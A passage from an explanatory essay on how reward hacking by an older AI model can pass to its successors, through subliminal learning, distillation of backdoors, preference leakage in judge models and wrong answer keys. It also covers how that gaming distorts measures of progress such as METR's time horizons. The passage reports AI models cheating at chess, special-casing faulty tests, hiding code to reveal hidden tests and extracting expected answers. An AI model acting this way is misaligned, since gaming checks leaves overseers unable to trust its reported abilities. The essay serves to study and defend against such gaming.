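| Students of the cheating teacher | 58.3% (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%) |
| Control students | at most 7.3% |

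Ten passes through lists of numbers might damage any model's good behaviour, so control students trained on numbers from either the unsteered model or models steered with random vectors of the same strength. Neither kind of training made them cheat more. Each student played only 64 games, so its cheating rate could be off by about 12 points in either direction, but the gap between the control students and the cheating teacher's students is much larger than that. The cheating teacher's students also won 43.2% of their games, which means that much of the cheating worked.

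No filter that searches for cheating would have helped, since the lists contained none. Still, the set-up made transfer easy in two ways. Logit distillation gives the student far more information than text does, and a trait produced by a steering vector is probably the easiest kind to pass on. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning works mostly by giving the student an internal shift that matches the teacher's, and that animal preferences which a steering vector could not produce did not transfer either. A model that had learned to cheat during RL might differ from its original in more complicated ways, and *Beyond Owls* does not test such a teacher.

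The paper also includes a more ordinary case, though not one about cheating, in which the teacher learned its trait through normal training and the student saw only text. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in a text, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They trained a student on the plain text of those answers, with anything about spelling or counting removed. The student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. The student could already count letters a little, just as the original chess model already cheated in about one game in ten, and it may be easier to strengthen an existing tendency than to pass on a new one.

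### Test scores that pass between models

An inflated score can spread in the same way. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on the questions and answers of GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, including the 198 questions they later used for evaluation. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 lists of numbers and answered 3,000 general questions, and the researchers trained students on one set or the other. None of the students' training text came from GPQA.

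The average score of four students rose from 26.3% to 29.4% after training on numbers, and to 31.1% after training on the general answers. Guessing would give 25%, so these students were still poor at science, but they had improved on a test they had never seen.

Part of that improvement did not come from the leaked exam. For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, Mansurov and colleagues repeated the training with a clean teacher that had not studied GPQA. Training on numbers from the clean teacher raised the student's score from 26.3% to 28.3%, while training on numbers from the contaminated teacher raised it to 29.8%. That difference is three questions out of 198, from one training run each, and could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for ordinary text. The student scored 31.3% after training on the contaminated teacher's answers and 26.3% after training on the clean teacher's, a difference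 of ten questions.

The results for numbers were clearer on ARC-Challenge, a set of easier science questions. The same student scored 56.3% with a teacher trained only on the benchmark's practice questions and 47.4% with a clean one. The researchers tested the student on different questions, so the numbers passed on something closer to a real skill than to memorized test answers.

If the GPQA result holds up, a company could publish an inflated score for M2 because M1 was trained on the test, even if M2 never was. The usual check for leaked questions is to search the training data for text from the test, and in M2's data that search would find nothing.

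Mansurov and colleagues got a very different result for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing certain odd words or numbers, and the teachers did so almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of such requests, slightly less than the original models' 2.2%. After logit distillation, students refused 20.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%.

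This matters because a lot of gaming is conditional. M1 overwrites tests when it is stuck and may write normal text the rest of the time. In the chess experiment, the teacher was being steered while it wrote its numbers, so every list could carry some trace of the steering. A habit that appears only when a coding task goes badly might leave much less of a trace in other text.

A backdoor may pass through text if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher a different backdoor, which made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists picked it up, answering in French for up to 17.0% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. But it needed 4.5 million lists, and it first answered in French only after about 3.4 million training examples. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 lists,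 which may partly explain why they failed to pass on a backdoor through text, although the models and training methods also differed.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Data that looks clean can also increase cheating in a way that is easier to explain. In one experiment, researchers kept only the honest solutions to programming problems and trained GPT-4o-mini on them. The model then cheated more than it had before the training.

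Each problem came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to cheat by writing code that treated the wrong test as a special case. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and with it the model cheated in 28% of its solutions. They then sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept only honest ones, and used a judge model and their own reading to remove any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples.

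The researchers then deleted the instruction from the examples, so that the solutions appeared to answer an ordinary request, and trained GPT-4o-mini on the result. The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in, training on honest solutions made the model cheat less, as one would expect.

The final code was honest, but some of the reasoning before it was less so. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to write code that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a workaround for the faulty test, decided to write the correct logic first, and never added the workaround. A filter that checks only the code would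 keep this example, and a student model trained on it would learn from the reasoning as well as the code.

The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples to test whether the effect was subliminal. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it. The researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal and that the visible reasoning caused at least part of it. They thought a subliminal part might explain why GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples, showed the strongest effect. The comparison would be more convincing with a model from another developer, since OpenAI's models may share some ancestry.

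Commenters on the experiment offered two other explanations. One suspected that the problems left after filtering offered little chance to cheat. On such problems, talking about cheating is about the closest a model can come to doing it, so training on these examples might still push the model toward cheating. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest solution even where cheating was tempting. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Another commenter wondered whether the filter had missed some cheats. The researchers had found and removed two or three that the judge model missed. They had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where spotting a cheat requires no judgment.

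A third explanation, which seems the most plausible, is that an instruction influences everything a model writes under it, even when the model doesn't follow it. If a developer deletes the instruction and trains on the text, the model learns to behave as though the instruction were always there. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, to make the benefits of a good prompt permanent. On this view, the same method made the effects of a bad prompt permanent, despite the filtering of outcomes. This explanation also fits the GPT-4.1 results, because a model that already thinks about cheating all the time would learn little from the reasoning but could still learn from the honest endings.

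Several commenters proposed training on the code alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the visible reasoning could not be the only cause. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable, but their results do not include it.

For the company with M1 and M2, this risk is more familiar than the one from number lists. The company would repeat the experiment by accident if it instructed M1 to pass the tests by any means while collecting training data, then removed that instruction from the data and kept the solutions that passed without cheating.

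### When hidden transfer works

Subliminal learning seems to need closely related models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the answers of their Qwen letter-counting teacher, and its accuracy stayed at 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for the control. Nemotron was capable of learning the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. Blank and colleagues suggest that different models represent the same concept in different internal directions, so a shift that represents "owl" in one model has no particular meaning in another.

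But the models may not have to be identical. In the digit experiments of Brockers and colleagues, a student with entirely new hidden layers, or even a different architecture, could still learn from noise as long as its output layers matched the teacher's. And two of the students that improved in Mansurov and colleagues' GPQA experiment were smaller models from the teacher's family, so they can't have started from the same weights as the teacher. A company probably avoids much of the problem if it pretrains M2 from scratch, whereas building M2 by training M1's base model further gives the closest possible match between the two.

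The type of distillation makes a large difference as well.

| What the teacher passed on | Student trained on text | Student trained by logit distillation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA score, through numbers (26.3% before) | 29.4% | 28.2% |
| Refusal backdoor (2.2% before) | 1.7% | 20.5% |
| French backdoor, through numbers | up to 17.0%, from 4.5 million lists | 23.5%, from 90,000 lists |
| Outputs of an arbitrary function (variance explained) | 0% | 38% |
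| Cheating at chess | not reported | 58.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues used a small random neural network to generate the arbitrary function in the table, so that no language model could already have the skill. The student learned part of the function from the teacher's probabilities, but only the format of the answers from the teacher's text. Logit distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company has for its own models.

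A student model may pick up another model's traits without imitating its outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used RL to train students that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model that preferred one animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student received only these scores. In 17 of 46 usable experiments, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small, and a fairly typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. When the researchers removed the part of the scores on which the two judges differed, the transfer stopped. Judges from another model family had no detectable effect. Kim and Choi also found some transfer from judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, but they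 did not test cheating.

Researchers disagree about how robust these results are. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that animal preferences transferred only when they used LoRA. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the evaluation used the same opening instruction as its training, and in 12.9% when there was no opening instruction, not far above the original 8.9%.

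Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA. The successful chess students used LoRA too, and the French backdoor almost vanished when Dubiński and colleagues applied LoRA to more parts of the model. But Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of their students and still reported gains on GPQA and ARC-Challenge. Knowledge of a test may change a teacher's output more broadly than a liking for wolves does, or some of those gains might disappear in repeated runs. A developer that trains all of M2's weights would face much less risk from subliminal learning if Nief and colleagues' result extends to cheating.

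Real training data also differs from the data used in all these experiments. It is larger and more varied than a set of number lists, and some of it is likely to involve the same tasks the older model cheated on. Dubiński and colleagues think this overlap could make transfer stronger, but they did not test it.

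## Older models as judges and as writers of answer keys

M1 can determine M2's scores even if a company keeps all of M1's text out of M2's training data. The company can use M1 to grade M2's answers, or it can save M1's old answers and use them as an answer key or as the baseline M2 has to beat.

### Judges that favour their own students

Judge models tend to overrate student models trained on the judge's own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this effect its name and studied three relationships between the model that writes the training data and the model that judges. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT. If M1 writes M2's worked examples and then grades M2, the writer and the judge are the same model, which is the closest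 of the three relationships.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained two small "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, using a separate copy of each for each set of answers. They started from pretrained versions without instruction training, because that training might already have given the students another model's style. The three large models then judged pairs of students against each other on two sets of open-ended questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

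Suppose students $i$ and $j$ learned from models $i$ and $j$, and let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$. The preference leakage score compares the win rate from a student's own teacher with the average of the two judges' figures, $\bar{W}_i = (W_{ii} + W_{ij})/2$, and does the same for the other student:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

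If GPT-4o gives its student 62% and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the first term is 12/50, or 24%. The student's quality can't explain the difference, because both judges graded the same student.

| Judges compared | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
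| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures how far two judges disagree about whose student is better, so a near-zero score, like those in the last row, doesn't rule out bias. GPT-4o and Llama may both have been fair, or their preferences may be so similar that each rated the other's student as highly as its own.

The score fell substantially only when the judge was far removed from the student's training data. In one variant, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. The score was still 19% to 22%, compared with 23.6% when the judge had written all the data itself. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the data's author, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. Li and colleagues ran these variants on only one pair of Mistral students,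 so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

The score also depended on how the student was trained. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of responses and the student trained on their choices. At least in this comparison, worked examples passed on far more of the judge's preferences than labels did. Mixing in other data reduced the effect proportionally, but no minimum share of the judge's data was needed for the effect to appear.

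### Why preference leakage is hard to spot

A developer can deal with ordinary self-preference, where a judge overrates its own answers, by not letting any model grade itself. That rule doesn't prevent preference leakage. Detecting it requires knowing which model's text the student learned from, and most companies don't publish their training data.

Asking a judge whether its own student wrote a response doesn't help either. When Li and colleagues tried this, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small text classifier trained to tell three students' responses apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students' responses clearly carry traces of their teachers, and the judges seem to respond to those traces without being able to identify them.

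Some of the traces are superficial. When the researchers had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the score for the GPT–Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and larger on writing and programming. Changing the judge's prompt did not help, but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

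Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on a public leaderboard. Three Vicuna models, trained on a GPT model's conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 ranked one place higher. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers few models and the two leaderboards differ in many other ways.

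### Judges that share the student's mistakes

A judge may favour a model from its own family even if that model never learned from it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers, with no model grading its own. A judge might score its own family higher only because that family's answers are better. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and other families' about 46%, an apparent bias of 16 points, while the Yi judge appeared to have none. But the other three judges also favoured Qwen's answers, giving them 54.4% support on average. They gave Yi's only 42.1%, compared with 49.7% from the Yi judge. For the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family about 7.6 points more support than the other judges did.

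The effect averaged 6.7 points over the four families. Awuni and colleagues found that this was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten. The effect did not shrink when they controlled for human verdicts on the same answers, so better quality probably doesn't explain it. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's answers as to each token of other families' answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

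Family is only a rough guide to how alike two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity directly, from the mistakes that models have in common. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree most of the time merely by being right.

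Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the weaker model higher.

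Using a judge from a different company avoids this only to some extent, because models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel and colleagues likewise found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Changing the type of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested commercial "decision models" alongside ordinary language models as graders and reports that the two kinds made many of the same errors.

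Kim and colleagues also tried using a strong model's answers as the key for marking other models. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high, because they shared some of its mistakes. Stronger models scored too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A key made from M1's answers could therefore underrate M2, which the company built to be better than M1.

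### What a wrong key does to a score

Let $e$ be the share of questions whose key is wrong. On the other questions a model has accuracy $a$, and on the miskeyed ones it repeats the key's error with probability $q$. Its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,q$$

The table shows four imaginary models facing a key with 10% errors.

| Model | $a$ | $q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 95% | 2% | 85.7% |
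| Weaker descendant of the key's author | 90% | 60% | 87.0% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Weaker descendant that repeats every error | 90% | 100% | 91.0% |

The weaker descendant beats the independent model, and if it repeats all the errors it beats a perfect one. For two models with accuracies $a_1 > a_2$ and repetition rates $q_1 < q_2$, the ranking reverses when

$$\frac{e}{1-e} > \frac{a_1-a_2}{q_2-q_1}$$

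For the first two models in the table, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.58, so their ranking is wrong once about 8.6% of the answer keys are wrong.

A $q$ of 60% is high, though. To repeat the author's error, a model must get the question wrong and also give the same wrong answer. If it fails on a third of the miskeyed questions and gives the author's answer in 60% of those cases, which is the average Kim and colleagues found, $q$ is only 20%. The independent model would then stay ahead until about 22% of the keys were wrong. Closely related models can get nearer to the table's 60%. Kim and colleagues found two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, that gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A model that similar to the author would reach a $q$ of 60% if it failed on 62% of the miskeyed questions.

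*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) provides some measurements of how often models agree with wrong labels. It examined a test set in which people had chosen the better of two responses, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to confirm that 191 of the labels were wrong. Three other models agreed with the wrong label on 17% to 27% of these. This probably underestimates $q$ in general, because a model checking the labels will miss the errors that models share.

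Ordinary mistakes in a key tend to lower every honest model's score by about the same amount. Gaming makes the errors more systematic. If the company builds the key from M1's accepted programs, and some of those return a fixed value whatever the input, an M2 that does the same would have a $q$ close to 100% on the tasks where M1 cheated, while an honest M2's would be close to zero. This prediction comes only from the formula, since none of these experiments built a key from a model known to cheat.

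### How a bad reference misleads a judge

Many tests combine an answer key with a judge, which decides whether each new response agrees with the stored reference answer. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversation. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked these 40 answers in *No Free Labels* and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 lost a minus sign, got zero, and said that the three points lie on a line.

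The researchers wrote correct references, added 160 questions of their own on business and finance, and had people mark 1,200 responses from six models. They measured how well judges agreed with the human markers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer correctly, using its own answer as the reference did not improve its judging. Its kappa was 0.13 with that reference, 0.16 with no reference, and 0.81 with a reference written by a person.

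A wrong reference can do harm. When judges were given deliberately wrong references, they rejected many correct responses, and a slightly wrong reference could be worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. Judges did occasionally detect the mistake and overrule it. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had checked them, so a model can write the reference as long as it is correct. A small judge with good references also agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

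Checking takes time that test developers don't always have. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark with 54 directories of code. Senior engineers scored 15 of them. A model scored the other 39, after being adjusted until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. The paper explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark. But on those 39 directories, a new model's result measures how closely it agrees with an older model.

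### Wrong keys in current benchmarks

Audits in 2026 have found enough wrong answer keys to make the 10% in the example seem reasonable. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine tests in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one, on tax returns, the keys came from an ordinary program that left out an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 keys, or 9%, and narrowed the gap between two models.

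Xiao and Cai also found a scorer that deleted decimal points before reading a number, and so read \$259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars. When they fixed it, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. No one had gamed the scorer, but a model that already rounded to whole dollars would have avoided the bug, and RL against this scorer would have taught other models to round. If M1 had learned to round and M2 had not, M1 would have looked far better at tax law than an equally able M2.

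For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks whose questions came mostly from textbooks, exams and experts. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% before the review and 78.7% after. On a benchmark of condensed matter theory, its score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one.

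For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it can reveal only the wrong keys that lowered the model's score. If the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, it passed and the question was not reviewed. Such a review therefore can't measure the term $eq$ in the formula, which is where an older model's influence would appear. Similarly, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by examining 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. An audit meant to find inherited errors should also sample questions that the new model passed.

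Errors in answer keys also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined how 114 models answered about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, and flagged questions where stronger models were less likely to match the key. Some of the errors it found had been copied from older datasets whose labels later developers accepted as correct. Others came from older automatic judges. For one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better wrongly said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel attribute this label to a judge's bias toward longer answers. Because the label became part of the key, a new model that chose the correct answer would be marked wrong.

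They also found that Skywork-Reward V2, a small model trained to score responses, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them, but it's impossible to tell which from the responses alone. Whatever the reason, it did well on a public leaderboard partly by matching wrong labels.

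### Win rates against stored answers

Open-ended questions often have no answer key, so a developer may store M1's answers and have a judge decide whether M2's are better. M2's score is its win rate against those stored answers, so anything in them that appeals to the judge for the wrong reasons lowers M2's score.

A simple model of the judge shows the effect. Let $\Delta q$ be M2's advantage in quality and $\Delta \ell$ its advantage in length, each measured by how much it sways the judge. The chance that the judge picks M2 is

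$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta q + \Delta \ell)}}$$

If M2's answers are better by $\Delta q = 0.4$ and equally long, M2 wins 60% of the time. If M1 has learned to pad its answers, so that $\Delta \ell = -0.8$, M2 wins only 40% of the time, even though its answers are still better. The company could raise M2's win rate by training it to pad its answers too, but that wouldn't make M2 better at anything users want.

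AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, made this kind of test popular. It has 805 questions, and in version 2.0 the same GPT-4 model both wrote the stored answers and judged the new ones. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues showed how much length affected the results. Asking the model to be brief cut its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking for more detail raised it to 64.3%. They then estimated how much length contributed to each verdict and calculated what the win rates would have been with answers of equal length. The corrected rates were 41.9% for the brief answers and 51.6% for the detailed ones.

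The correction works well for length because length is easy to measure, but it can't remove a bias that nobody has thought to measure, such as a preference for confident claims that all tests pass. Biases also vary between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judge models and found that one, Skywork, did not share the others' length bias. If M1 learned to score well with one judge, it may lose part of its advantage under another.

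A weak opponent does less harm when a developer only wants to rank new models against each other. If M1's padding lowers every honest model's win rate by a similar amount, their order may well stay the same. The order becomes unreliable when some new models pad and others don't, and the win rate is misleading as a measure of progress since M1.

No single test replaced AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder questions, and its rankings closely follow those from people's votes on difficult questions at LMArena, but a judge model still compares new answers with stored ones. LMArena itself has two models answer a visitor's question and lets the visitor choose between them, so it needs neither stored answers nor a judge model. The incentive to game the test remains, because a model can learn to exploit people's tastes too. For coding and maths, developers rely more on tests and answers that a program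 can check, so the scores again depend on who or what wrote the answer key.

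## Measuring progress against an older model's inflated score

An older model's inflated score can distort a comparison with a newer model, even if the older model supplies no text, labels or verdicts. In the running example, the company reported 60% for M1, but five of those points came from overwritten tests. M2 scored 58% without gaming, so it looked worse than M1. The size of the error depends on whether the company subtracts the scores, divides them, or uses several to work out whether progress is speeding up.

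### Capability plus gaming

A model's score can be written as

$$S = C + G$$

where $C$ is capability, the score the model would get if it had no shortcuts, and $G$ is gaming, the amount that shortcuts add. The measured gain from an older model to a newer one is then

$$S_2 - S_1 = (C_2 - C_1) + (G_2 - G_1)$$

The company wants to know how much real ability improved from the older model, M1, to the newer model, M2. But it sees only the change in score, which also includes any change in the points gained by gaming. If gaming adds five points to each model's score, those points cancel and the measured gain is right.

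Dividing one score by the other doesn't remove the error the way subtracting does. Suppose that on a hard test the true score doubles from 10% to 20%, and gaming adds five points to both. The difference is still ten points, but the published scores are 15% and 25%, a ratio of only 1.67. On an easy test, where people often compare failure rates, equal gaming makes progress look faster than it is. If the true score rises from 90% to 95%, the failure rate halves. With three points of gaming on each side, it seems to drop from 7% to 2%, a cut of more than two thirds.

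When only the older model gamed the test, the measured gain is too small by exactly $G_1$. If $G_1$ is five points, M2 must improve by five points before the company sees any improvement. A single inflated score in a series causes two errors. For example, if three models have capabilities of 50, 52 and 58, and only the second cheats, gaining eight points, the published scores are 50, 60 and 58. The second model seems to have improved by ten points instead of two, and the third seems to have lost two points although it actually improved by six.

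Equal gaming in points is a convenient assumption, and probably an unrealistic one. Models often cheat because they are stuck, as o4-mini did on the Countdown puzzles, and a stronger model gets stuck less often. Suppose instead that a model gets away with cheating on a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks it can't solve. Then

$$S = C + \gamma(1-C), \qquad 1-S = (1-\gamma)(1-C)$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, two models with capabilities of 50% and 60% score 60% and 68%, so subtracting the scores makes a ten-point gain look like eight. The ratio of failure rates is still correct here, because the measured rate falls from 40% to 32% and the true rate from 50% to 40%, both cuts of one fifth. So no single way of comparing scores is safe against gaming in general.

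$C$ is also hard to measure, because nobody observes what a model would have done without the shortcut. M1 cheated on 50 tasks out of 1,000, but it might have solved ten of them honestly if the tests had been locked. Its capability would then be 56% and its gaming four points. Even if the company finds every cheat, it can know only that M1's capability is between 55% and 60%. That range is narrow, but for some real models it is very wide.

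### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take people. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, for example, and training a robust image model about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. That length is the time a person needs, and the model may finish much faster.

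To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The usual curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At $t = h$ the chance of success is one half. With $b = 1$ and a horizon of 10 hours, a model would succeed on 20% of 40-hour tasks. If cheating raised that to 50%, those tasks on their own would point to a horizon of 40 hours. Long tasks are scarce, too. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few successful cheats on long tasks can move the estimate a long way.

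METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

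| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The second is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research work, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

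Each row rests on a different assumption about what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done honestly. Counting cheats as failures assumes that it would have solved none of those tasks, while counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Sampling error aside, its real horizon should therefore lie between 11.3 and 270 hours, provided METR caught all the cheating. An undetected cheat counts as a success even in the first row, so 11.3 hours could be too high. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were otherwise like the rest. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, those tasks were harder for it than others of the same length, and leaving them out overstates its horizon.

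Now suppose OpenAI builds a successor that never cheats and has a time horizon of 24 hours. Researchers usually express progress on this scale in doublings:

$$\log_2\frac{24}{11.3} \approx 1.1, \qquad \log_2\frac{24}{270} \approx -3.5$$

The successor is about one doubling ahead of the 11.3-hour figure, 1.6 doublings behind the 71-hour figure, and at least 3.5 behind the 270-hour figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the pace on METR's original chart as one doubling every four months. At that rate, the successor is either four months ahead of its predecessor or 14 months behind it. Even the favourable comparison isn't conclusive, because the successor's 24 hours is well inside the 11.3-hour figure's interval of 5 to 40 hours.

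This example treats all doublings as equal, but they may not be. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The same amount of gaming could add several doublings in one part of the scale and very little in another.

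Errors that affect every model in the same way distort the trend less than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10% in any version of the analysis. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the ratio between any two of them is still right. Cheating doesn't affect every model equally. For GPT-5.6 Sol alone, counting cheating attempts as successes rather than failures changes the horizon by a factor of at least 24.

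A chart of time horizons also depends on keeping old and new results comparable. METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out some that were no longer publicly available.

The November update added tasks much longer than those in the original set and some more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", the open-ended work included designing new evaluations. METR's researchers judged the results themselves and, according to Newsroom America, found none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks should make estimates of horizons above 16 hours less dependent on a handful of results. When experts mark open-ended tasks, a model has no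 test file to overwrite, although it can still learn to please an expert without doing good work.

### Speed-ups and finishing lines

Some tests measure how much faster a model can make a piece of code, with no pass mark. Anthropic uses one of these tests, on code that trains a language model, to judge how good its models are at AI research. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported speed-ups of 16.53×, 34× and 51.91× for three successive models, the last of them Mythos Preview.

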